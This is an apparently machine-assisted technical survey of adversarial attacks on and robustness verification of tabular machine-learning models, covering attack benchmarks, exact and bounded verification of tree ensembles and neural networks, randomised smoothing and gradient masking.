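*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared L∞ and L2 attacks on 11 tabular datasets. The models were logistic regression, a small standard neural network and two transformers for tabular data, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The benchmark includes no trees, and its gradient-based attacks would fail on them, so its results can show how the attacks behave but not whether trees or networks are more robust.

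Three of the attacks use L∞. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature in one step, while the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take several smaller ones. The other two use L2. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current point, applies the L2 formula above to estimate the nearest boundary, and repeats this until the prediction flips. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the change's length and a penalty for failing to fool the model.

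The L∞ attacks generally succeeded more often. They were consistently better on Adult and Compas, two datasets with many categorical columns, whereas nearly all the attacks did well on Electricity. On two wine-quality datasets, He and colleagues found that L∞ attacks reached high success rates at a much smaller ε, and therefore describe DeepFool as less efficient. But because $r_\infty \le r_2$, a perfect L∞ attack never needs a larger ε than a perfect L2 attack, and with the 11 wine features it could need one up to 3.3 times smaller. The difference in ε alone is therefore weak evidence that L∞ attacks are more efficient.

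He and colleagues also chose a common budget for each attack, 0.3 for the L∞ attacks and 1 for the L2 attacks, with numerical features scaled from 0 to 1. How these budgets compare depends on the number of columns:

- **Wine quality, 11 columns:** changing every feature by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 0.995. The L2 attacks may therefore make any change that the L∞ attacks may make. If an L2 attack fails where an L∞ attack succeeds, the search is at fault, and not the budget.
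- **Adult, 105 columns after preprocessing:** the same L∞ budget allows an L2 length of up to 3.1, so the L∞ attacks can make many changes that the L2 attacks can't.

Success rates also depend on how well an attack is tuned. Against FT-Transformer on the MiniBooNE dataset, BIM's success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as its budget grew. This can't happen with an exact attack, since a larger budget still allows all the smaller changes. Success stayed high when He and colleagues used more, smaller steps.

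The L2 attacks were usually less noticeable than the L∞ attacks. He and colleagues measured noticeability by the L2 length of the change, the number of features changed, the share of adversarial examples that were outliers, and the size of each change relative to the feature's usual spread. On Compas, all the examples from the L∞ attacks were outliers, compared with 6–9% for Carlini–Wagner and 22–51% for DeepFool. On numerical datasets, the L∞ attacks typically changed 80–100% of the features, compared with 17–80% for DeepFool. On the breast cancer data, however, even the L2 attacks produced outliers 67–93% of the time.

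Part of this difference comes from the attacks' objectives. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for a small change, while the L∞ attacks search for a damaging change within the budget, with no penalty for using all of it. An L∞ attack that searched for the smallest successful change would probably be less noticeable than the three L∞ attacks here. The L2 attacks also have an advantage on the first measure because they are designed to keep L2 length small.

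Some reported L2 lengths are too large for the common L∞ budgets. On the phoneme dataset, which has five features, PGD's changes to the inputs of logistic regression had an average L2 length of 1.27. With a limit of 0.3 per feature, the length couldn't exceed 0.67, so at least some of the comparisons must have used larger L∞ budgets.

Some of the very small changes came from failed attacks. Against logistic regression on the same dataset, Carlini–Wagner changed none of the features, so it can't have fooled the model on any input the model had classified correctly. He et al. found that the attack's changes were often hard to notice but ineffective. In their overall comparison, DeepFool had the best balance between success and noticeability.

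## How is the smallest fooling change computed or bounded?

DeepFool and the other attacks in *TabAttackBench* are best-effort, so the changes they find may not be the smallest. To prove that no smaller change works, a method has to account for infinitely many nearby inputs. Tree ensembles make this search finite because they divide the input space into boxes and the score is constant within each one, so one check per box is enough. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

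Many tools check whether any change within a given ε can flip the prediction, which is enough to compute the robust test error. To find the minimal distance, one can repeat the check with a larger or smaller ε. Chen and colleagues use ten steps of binary search, which narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

### Why no known method is fast for every model

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into trees. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not-B or C". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time, and such an algorithm exists only if P = NP.

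In the translation from 3-SAT, each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables in turn. In a puzzle with 13 clauses, the one leaf that corresponds to the clause being false has the value −13, and the others have the value 1. An input that satisfies every clause scores 13. If any clause is false, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. The score can therefore be positive only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for deciding whether any ensemble's prediction can flip would also solve 3-SAT. The argument holds for every distance measure.

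The problem is no easier for neural networks in the worst case. According to Wang and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete for networks that use the ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in neural networks. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, a) for an input a, so it is either on (a is positive) or off. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of states.

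These proofs concern worst-case models, which are built to encode logic problems. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such models, so trained models may be much easier to analyse.

### An exact answer from a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the nearest adversarial example by writing the whole ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and some of the variables can only be 0 or 1. Their example is a single tree with two features and four leaves:

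| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_0 < 1$ | −2 |
| 2 | $1 \le x_0 < 2$ | 1 |
| 3 | $x_0 \ge 2$ and $x_1 < 1$ | −1 |
| 4 | $x_0 \ge 2$ and $x_1 \ge 1$ | 2 |

The original input, $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 3$, reaches leaf 1 and scores −2. The attacker needs a score of at least 0.

Each test in the tree has a variable that equals 1 if the test is true: $p_0$ for $x_0 < 2$, $p_1$ for $x_0 < 1$ and $p_2$ for $x_1 < 1$. Each leaf also has a variable, $l_1$ to $l_4$, which equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf. The constraints tie these variables together:

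| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $p_1 \le p_0$ | A value below 1 is also below 2 |
| $l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1$ | The input reaches one leaf |
| $l_1 + l_2 = p_0 = 1 - (l_3 + l_4)$ | The first test decides between leaves 1–2 and leaves 3–4 |
| $l_1 \le p_1 \le 1 - l_2$ | The second test decides between leaves 1 and 2 |
| $l_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_4$ | The third test decides between leaves 3 and 4 |
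| $-2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0$ | The model misclassifies the input |

For L2, the program minimises the squared distance,

$$4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2.$$

The first three terms add up to 0 if $x_0$ stays below 1, to 1 if it rises to 1, and to 4 if it rises to 2. The last term adds 4 if $x_1$ drops from 3 to just below 1. For L∞, the program has an extra variable $b$ and minimises it subject to

$$2 - p_0 - p_1 \le b, \qquad 2p_2 \le b,$$

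so $b$ must be at least as large as the change to either feature.

The solution is to raise $x_0$ to 1. The input then reaches leaf 2 and scores 1, at a distance of 1 under both measures. Leaf 4 would also fool the model, but at a distance of 2. Reaching leaf 3 requires changing both features by 2, so its L∞ distance is 2 but its L2 distance is √8, or about 2.8.

In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, but identical tests share one variable, and constraints like $p_1 \le p_0$ keep the tests on each feature consistent. Otherwise, the solver could combine leaves that no single input can reach. Extra constraints can also enforce the data's format. For example, if a category is encoded as several columns, exactly one of which is 1, a single equation prevents the attack from choosing two categories at once.

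The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets the 0–1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower limit on the distance. It then sets one variable to 0 and to 1 in turn, and repeats the process on both branches. It can drop any branch whose limit is above the distance of the best adversarial example found so far. The fractional limit alone is a poor estimate of the exact distance. For ordinary boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s, Chen and colleagues report an average fractional limit of 0.016, while the exact L∞ distance averaged 0.057.

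The exact solution took an average of 23 seconds per image on that model. On the same paper's breast cancer model it took 0.012 seconds, and on HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions, it took 68 minutes.

Another exact approach is to give the ensemble to an SMT solver, which combines logic with arithmetic. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) does this for a 100-tree, 2,380-leaf XGBoost model of ground movement. It writes each tree as nested if-then-else expressions and rounds thresholds and leaf values to the 32-bit precision that XGBoost uses. Otherwise, the solver and the real model could give different results for an input almost exactly on a threshold.

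### Two shortcuts for L∞

If every tree is a stump, the problem under L∞ is much easier. Because each stump tests one feature and the L∞ budget limits each feature separately, Andriushchenko and Hein can split the problem into one small problem per feature. If $g_k$ is the sum of all stumps that test feature $k$, and $y$ is the true class (+1 or −1), then the lowest margin the attacker can reach is

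$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \; \min_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} y\,g_k(x_k + \delta_k).$$

Each $g_k$ is a step function. The algorithm sorts its thresholds, calculates its value on every step within ε of the input, and keeps the lowest. It then adds up the lowest values for all features. If the total is positive, no change within ε can flip the prediction. Otherwise, moving each feature to its lowest step gives an adversarial example. Sorting is the slowest part, so the running time for $T$ stumps is $O(T \log T)$.

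A deeper tree tests several features, so its contribution no longer splits in this way. One tree alone is still easy to check, because each leaf corresponds to a box and the distance to a box is simple to compute. For an ensemble, Andriushchenko and Hein let each tree independently pick the worst leaf that the attacker could reach:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta).$$

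If the right-hand side is positive, the input is certified. The calculation visits each leaf at most once, so it is fast enough to repeat during training.

The bound can be too pessimistic because the worst leaves may require contradictory changes. Suppose a feature has the value 0.5. One tree contributes 0.5 to the score but −0.3 if the feature rises to 0.6, and another contributes 0.5 but −0.3 if it falls to 0.4. With ε = 0.15, the bound is the sum of the two worst values, −0.6. The feature can't rise and fall at once, so the true minimum is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the input is safe. The stump algorithm would find this minimum because it considers all the stumps on a feature together.

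### Why L2 is harder

Under L2, the features share one budget, so the attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross. Suppose a model scores an input at 9, and four stumps on different features could lower that score:

| Stump | Change needed to flip it | Squared change | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 7 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 1 |

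With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the attacker can flip every stump within reach (A, B and D) and doesn't have to choose among them. Flipping all three lowers the score by 10.5 and changes the prediction.

An L2 budget of 0.5 allows squared changes that add up to 0.25. Starting with the largest drop, C, leaves room only for D, and their total drop of 8 is too small. Starting with the largest drop per unit of squared change gives D and then B, for a total drop of 4.5, and nothing else fits. Only A and B together work, using exactly 0.25 and lowering the score by 9.5. An exact method has to find such combinations, and there may be no quick way to do so when there are many stumps.

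This is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues show that any knapsack problem can be turned into an ensemble of stumps. For L2, an item of weight $w$ and value $v$ becomes a stump whose threshold is √$w$ from the input's feature value and which lowers the score by $v$ when it flips. Knapsack is NP-complete, so checking a stump ensemble under L2 is too. The same proof works for every distance that adds up powers of the feature changes.

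L0 is easy again, because every changed feature counts as 1. The algorithm finds the largest drop that each feature can cause, sorts the features by it, and takes as many from the top as the budget allows. The results for exact verification are:

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
| Boosted stumps | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(T + d \log d)$ | NP-complete |
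| Boosted trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Andriushchenko and Hein's per-tree bound remains valid under L2, but it computes each tree's worst case separately, allowing the full perturbation budget for each one. In the example, it certifies only changes shorter than 0.4, although the smallest fooling change has an L2 length of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues get a better bound for stumps with dynamic programming. They divide the budget into small steps and process the features one by one, recording the lowest score the attacker can reach with each amount of budget. They round in the attacker's favour, so a certificate is never wrong. They tested the method under L1, the sum of the absolute feature changes, where features also share a budget. On five ensembles of 20 stumps, the certified error was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact error, and the method was 40 to 120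 times faster than the exact solver. However, the exact solver needed only about 0.1 seconds or less per input, so exact solutions are practical for models this small even though the problem is NP-complete.

### Tighter bounds from groups of trees

The per-tree bound ignores conflicts between trees, while the exact program accounts for all of them. Chen and colleagues developed a method for L∞ that can stop anywhere between the two. It relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a set overlap, some point lies in all of them.

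The method first discards every leaf that the attacker can't reach within ε. It then builds a graph of the remaining leaves, connecting two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. By the property above, a single input can reach a given set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when those leaves are all connected to each other, which is called a clique. The clique with the worst total gives the exact answer, but listing all cliques takes exponential time in general. If the number of features is fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the number of trees, although the exponent is the number of features.

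To save time, the method lists cliques only within groups of two to four trees. The leaves in a clique overlap in a smaller box, so the method can treat each group as a single larger tree whose leaves are these boxes. Adding up the worst leaf of each group gives a valid bound, and merging groups tightens it. In the earlier example, putting the two conflicting trees in the same group removes the error.

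On nine datasets, the resulting bounds for ordinary boosted trees averaged 66% to 100% of the exact average distance. For HIGGS, the average bound was 0.0022, compared with an exact average of 0.0028, but it took 1.3 seconds per input to compute instead of 68 minutes. The exact averages for HIGGS and three other large models cover only 50 inputs, while the bounds cover 500.

The method needs a correction for L2, because the region an attacker can reach is a ball rather than a box. Suppose one leaf requires $x_1$ to rise by 0.4 and another requires $x_2$ to rise by 0.4. Their boxes overlap, and an L2 budget of 0.5 is enough to reach either box, but reaching the overlap takes √0.32, or about 0.57. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the distance to the overlap each time they combine leaves. In tests under L1 with 20 trees, their certified error equalled the exact error on four of five datasets.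 On the fifth, the certified error was 8.8% and the exact error was 8.6%.

### Boosted ensembles designed for fast verification

One can train models that are easier to verify instead of improving the verifier. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced this idea for ensembles whose trees vote on the class, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extended it to boosting. Both use "large-spread" ensembles, in which any two trees that split on the same feature must have thresholds more than 2ε apart. A feature that can move by ε in either direction can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so changes that affect different trees never conflict.

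Under L∞, the per-tree bound is exact. The verifier finds the worst reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the leaf values, which takes time linear in the size of the ensemble.

Under L2 and L0, the trees still share a budget, and verification remains NP-hard because the trees are boosted. When trees vote, each flipped tree counts for one vote, so the attacker picks the trees that need the smallest changes to flip. Boosted trees contribute different amounts, so the attacker has to weigh the change each tree needs against its effect, as in the knapsack problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* solves this with dynamic programming, which is fast if the budget can be expressed in a small number of steps.

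The training algorithm extends LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, by excluding any threshold too close to a threshold in an earlier tree. On three two-class datasets, the models designed for L∞ matched the accuracy of ordinary models to two decimal places, and the models for L0 and L1 lost at most three percentage points of accuracy.

The speedup depended on the data. For 500 inputs from Webspam, a dataset of spam and ordinary web pages, the new verifier took 4 seconds at the largest L∞ budget, while SILVA, an exact verifier for tree ensembles, took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary model of the same size. On MNIST, both took 3 seconds at the largest budget.

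The L∞ budgets were all 0.03 or less. With the budget of 0.3 that researchers often use for MNIST, thresholds in different trees would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so no pixel could appear in more than two trees. It is unclear whether the model would stay accurate under this restriction. The experiments also didn't include L2.

### Verifying neural networks

A ReLU network can also be written as a mixed-integer program. Suppose a neuron's input $a$ must lie between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$. Its output $z$ then satisfies

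$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge a, \quad z \le Up, \quad z \le a - L(1-p),$$

where $p$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Setting $p = 1$ forces $z = a$, and setting $p = 0$ forces $z = 0$. Andriushchenko and Hein note that solving such programs takes exponential time in the number of hidden neurons. A small perturbation budget helps, because a neuron that can't switch within the budget doesn't need a 0–1 variable.

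Bound propagation is faster. It encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions of its input and passes these limits through the network, layer by layer. If the resulting lower limit on the margin is positive, the input is certified. As with the per-tree bound, considering the parts separately makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose a network's score is

$$0.4 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, x),$$

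with the two ReLUs in separate neurons and $x$ between −1 and 1. The score is always 0.4. But a method that bounds the first neuron from below and the second from above with straight lines can prove only that the score is at least −0.1.

Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. Both neurons are linear in each half, so the bounds become exact and prove that the score is 0.4. A real network may require very many splits.

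This combination is the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 neural network verification competition. The tool adjusts the linear bounds by gradient ascent, runs on graphics processors and uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition has grown, with eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 13 tools listed in the 2026 results.

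The 2026 benchmarks included vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million parameters, so tools can at least attempt networks of this size. This doesn't show that they can certify such networks against changes of a useful size, since a question about a tiny change can be easy even for a large network. A tool scores nothing if it runs out of time, and the time limits for all the questions in a benchmark can total at most six hours.

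Rounding errors affect these tools too, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which real networks don't use. Since 2026, the competition has accepted a counterexample as proof against another tool's certificate only if the counterexample works without any tolerance when the organisers run the network.

### Randomised smoothing for L2

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise, gives an L2 guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. With two classes, if the noise has standard deviation σ and a share $q$ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning class, no change shorter than

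$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can alter the result. Here, $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $q$ of a normal distribution lies. It is 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

The formula is derived from the worst case. Moving the input shifts all its noisy copies equally, and the winning share falls fastest if a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the two classes. For the share to be $q$, this boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ from the input. The vote is tied when the shifted input reaches the boundary. Any other arrangement of the classes allows a shift at least as long before the vote is tied.

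The true share $q$ is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from a sample, and the sample size limits the certified distance. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, $q$ is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 2.5σ. If all of 100,000 copies do, the distance is about 3.8σ. Raising σ increases these distances, but the added noise makes the inputs harder to classify and usually lowers accuracy.

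The method only requires running the network many times, so it works for networks of any size. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein called it the only scalable certification method, but noted that tight certificates for distances other than L2 were an open research question. An L2 certificate implies a weak one for L∞, because $r_\infty$ is at least $r_2/\sqrt{d}$. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a certified L2 distance of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ distance of only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step.

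### A model that is easy to certify can still be easy to fool

Under L∞, boosted trees are generally easier to certify than neural networks. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, describe exact verification as generally possible for tree ensembles, though it takes a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art networks. Part of this difference is due to size, since a mixed-integer solver can also verify a network with a few dozen neurons exactly. Under L2, trees have less of an advantage. The fast exact algorithm for stumps no longer works, and randomised smoothing is available for both kinds of model if one is willing to use the smoothed model instead of the original.

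A verifier's running time is a poor indicator of how far away the nearest adversarial example is. For example, a stump whose threshold is 0.001 from the input takes almost no time to verify, yet a change of 0.001 fools it.

On six tabular datasets, Gerlach and colleagues found that ordinary boosted trees were among the fastest models to verify, taking about a tenth as long as random forests, but also among the least robust. Differences in model size may explain part of the difference in speed. A boosting method designed for robustness was among the most robust models compared, and was still often faster to verify than most of the forests.

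Chen and colleagues' timings don't show a consistent relationship between the size of the smallest fooling change and the time needed to compute it exactly. Robust training increased the average size on both Fashion-MNIST and the tabular dataset ijcnn, but the time per input rose from 19 to 41 minutes on Fashion-MNIST and fell from 4.6 to 2.5 seconds on ijcnn.

A model can also be easy to fool even when its smallest fooling change is hard to compute. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model to resist L0 attacks on digits. The exact solver was still running after a day, so they used the best adversarial examples found within an hour. The model was much harder to fool than the original under L0, but considerably easier under L1, L2 and L∞. Because the searches were unfinished, the smallest changes that fool it may be even smaller than those found.

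## When does a weak attack make boosted trees look robust?

Exact solvers can take minutes or hours per input, so many studies use best-effort attacks instead. Researchers designed most of these attacks for neural networks, and some fail almost completely on trees. A failed attack leaves the model's accuracy high, which is easy to mistake for robustness. Rajhans and Khawarev tried several attacks on one XGBoost model with the same L∞ budgets. Its accuracy across those budgets averaged 98% under one attack and 36% under another.

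### Why estimated gradients fail on trees

Gradient attacks have no direction to follow on a tree ensemble, because the slope is zero inside every box. An attacker who can't compute slopes can try to estimate them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, developed an attack that does this for neural networks whose class probabilities are visible but whose weights are not. For each feature $i$, ZOO evaluates the loss $L$ slightly above and slightly below the current value:

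$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here, $e_i$ is a change of 1 in feature $i$ alone, and $h$ is 0.0001 in their experiments.

In the ten-stump example, every feature is at 0.03 and every threshold is at 0.05. Moving any one feature to 0.0301 or 0.0299 leaves the score at 1.0, so the estimated slope is zero for all ten features, even though raising six of them by 0.02 flips the prediction. If a feature were at 0.04995 instead, the two queries would fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the estimated slope would be −0.2/0.0002 = −1,000. The estimate is therefore either zero or very large, and neither value shows how far away a threshold is.

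A wider step can fix this. With $h = 0.03$, the queries are at 0.06 and 0, and the estimate is $-0.2/0.06 \approx -3.3$, which correctly indicates that raising the feature lowers the score. But the right width depends on where the thresholds are, which the attacker may not know.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found masking in seven of nine uncertified neural network defences from a single conference. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Some of those defences included steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding-like operations on the input. Boosted trees also lack a usable gradient, though this is not an intended defence.

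### Three attacks on the same tree ensembles

Rajhans and Khawarev trained XGBoost models and random forests on four security datasets: one of phishing and legitimate web addresses, two of network traffic with and without intrusions (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT), and one of encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). They attacked each model at ten L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy over these budgets.

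They compared ZOO with two attacks that don't need slopes of the score. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses only the predicted class. It starts from a misclassified point and repeats three steps:

1. Search along the line to the original input until the prediction changes, which locates the decision boundary.
2. Query random points around that boundary point, and use their predicted classes to estimate which direction leads further into the misclassified region.
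3. Move in that direction, then search back towards the original input.

Attacks that use only the predicted class can work on trees because points on opposite sides of a boundary get different classes, even if the score is flat on both sides. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) gives a related reason, treating the distance to the boundary as a function of the attacker's direction. If a threshold is 0.02 away on one feature, the distance is 0.02 straight along that feature and 0.028 at an angle of 45 degrees. It changes gradually between those directions, although the score jumps at the threshold. In more complicated ensembles, the distance can also jump when a small change in direction makes the path miss a box where the class differs.

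*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's score but not its slopes. It starts with a change that uses the full budget, then repeatedly picks a random group of features, moves each to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and keeps the new values if they bring the score closer to a misclassification. For images, the group is a square of neighbouring pixels. In the ten-stump example with a budget of 0.03, moving a feature to its upper limit of 0.06 flips a stump and lowers the score, so the attack can make the six flips it needs a few at a time.

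The robustness indices were:

| Dataset | Features | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 48 | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| | | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 43 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| | | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 10 | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
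| | | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 83 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| | | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

Under ZOO, XGBoost looks more robust than the random forest on all four datasets. Under Square Attack, it looks less robust on three of them, although the difference is large only on the phishing data. Since any adversarial example an attack finds is a real failure of the model, the lower robustness figures are closer to the truth.

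ZOO had some success against the forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to smoother boundaries from averaging many trees. But a forest's score is also constant inside each box. The forests were deeper than the XGBoost models, with up to 12 splits in a row against 6 on the first two datasets, so ZOO's queries may have had more thresholds to cross. ZOO did well against the forest on NF-ToN-IoT, and the paper suggests this is because ZOO estimates slopes better when there are fewer features. But ZOO did slightly better still on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features.

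### How far the figures can be trusted

Giving ZOO more queries didn't make it more effective against XGBoost on the phishing data. XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 when ZOO estimated slopes for all the features instead of 12% of them, and at 0.920 when it took 200 steps instead of 20. The starting values differ because the two tests used different samples. The forest's index fell slightly in both tests. On UNSW-NB15, estimating more slopes lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

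Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to step-shaped scores. Their tests support a narrower claim, because they varied the number of queries but not the width $h$. A larger $h$ might have made ZOO stronger.

The difference in query counts doesn't explain ZOO's poor results. On the phishing data, ZOO made 980 queries per input at each perturbation budget, while Square Attack made 150. HopSkipJump ran for eight rounds with 20 random samples per round, plus its line searches.

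Square Attack and HopSkipJump would probably have worked better with more queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack's default schedule for 10,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright started HopSkipJump with 100 samples per round and allowed up to 25,000 queries. On a network for MNIST digits, the median L∞ distance that HopSkipJump found was 0.235 after 1,000 queries and 0.136 after 20,000. When Cheng and colleagues attacked a boosted-tree model of the HIGGS data, the average L2 distance also fell, from 0.35 after about 4,200 queries to 0.17 after about 29,600. XGBoost's true index on the phishing data is therefore probably below 0.362.

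The samples were small, with 300 test inputs for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. But Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and XGBoost's index averaged 0.53 to 0.58 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack, depending on the dataset. The standard deviation was at most 0.035. The gap between these two attacks is therefore reliable, but a difference such as 0.460 versus 0.482 could be due to chance.

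It is less clear why XGBoost did so much worse than the random forest on the phishing data. The attacks could set the two- and three-valued columns to values that no real web address has, and whether this fools a model depends on where its thresholds lie. The gap may therefore partly reflect how each library places thresholds.

In the same study, Rajhans and Khawarev retrained the models after enlarging the training set by a quarter with examples from Square Attack at the full budget of 0.3. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001, but the forest's index fell by 0.049. On UNSW-NB15, the index rose by 0.075 for XGBoost and 0.156 for the forest.

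Training on one attack's examples can make a model resistant mainly to that attack. But XGBoost's index on UNSW-NB15 also rose by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which suggests that the improvement there was more general. On the phishing data, retraining slightly lowered XGBoost's index under ZOO, from 0.977 to 0.928.

### A weak attack on the neural network

Rajhans and Khawarev also attacked a small neural network on two of the datasets, using only gradient-based methods. The network's index was 0.610 on the phishing data and 0.692 on UNSW-NB15 under the fast gradient sign method, and 0.725 and 0.733 under projected gradient descent (PGD). The iterative attack, PGD, therefore looked weaker than the single-step one, although it should normally be stronger.

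PGD was weak because its steps were too small. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a feature by at most 0.10, even when the budget was 0.30. The single-step method used the whole budget. Rajhans and Khawarev blame the clipping of changes at the edge of the budget, and mistakenly write that ten steps of 0.01 cover a budget of 0.30. At budgets above 0.10, PGD never reached the edge, so clipping can't explain its weakness there.

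Their own test of other step sizes fits the simpler explanation. On UNSW-NB15, PGD's index was 0.776 with steps of 0.005 and fell to 0.674 with steps of 0.10. It dropped below the single-step method's 0.713 at a step size of 0.05, the smallest they tried that let ten steps cover the full budget.

An iterative attack that does worse than a single-step attack is one of five warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. The others are:

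- Attacks without access to the model's internals do better than attacks with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- An unlimited budget doesn't lead to a 100% success rate.

In this case, a badly tuned attack, not masked gradients, caused the warning sign. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) also caution in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case of masking, so a model can pass all five checks and still have useless gradients.

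The network's figures don't show whether trees or networks are more robust. On the phishing data, the network's 0.610 is far below XGBoost's 0.980 under ZOO but far above XGBoost's 0.362 under Square Attack, so which model looks more robust depends on the attack used on XGBoost. The network was also less accurate before any attack, at 0.857, which lowers its index at every budget.

Rajhans and Khawarev considered attacks with access to gradients strictly stronger than Square Attack, so they didn't run Square Attack on the network. An attacker with gradients can do at least as well as one without them, but a particular gradient attack may use them badly. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack could beat gradient attacks on standard network benchmarks.

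### An attack that moves from leaf to leaf

An attacker who knows a tree model can use its structure. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* describes an attack that searches over combinations of leaves, one from each tree, instead of over feature values. Each valid combination corresponds to a box, and the point in the box closest to the original input is easy to compute by moving each feature that is outside the box's range to the nearest edge and leaving the others unchanged.

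The attack starts from a random misclassified point and examines neighbouring combinations, which differ from the current one in a single tree. Trees that share a threshold may change together. The attack moves to the misclassified neighbour closest to the original input and repeats this step until no misclassified neighbour is closer. It runs this search from 20 random starting points and returns the best result.

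An attack that moves between leaves can avoid local minima that stop other attacks. Suppose a single tree misclassifies an input at (0, 0) if $x_1$ rises to 0.6, or if $x_2$ rises to 0.3 while $x_1$ stays below 0.6. An attack that has reached (0.6, 0) is at an L2 distance of 0.6. Lowering $x_1$ slightly restores the correct prediction, and raising $x_2$ slightly increases the distance. An attack that accepts only small improvements therefore stops there, because following the boundary to a closer misclassified point would take it through (0.6, 0.3), at a distance of 0.67. The leaf-based attack moves directly to the other misclassified leaf, whose closest point is (0, 0.3), at a distance of 0.3.

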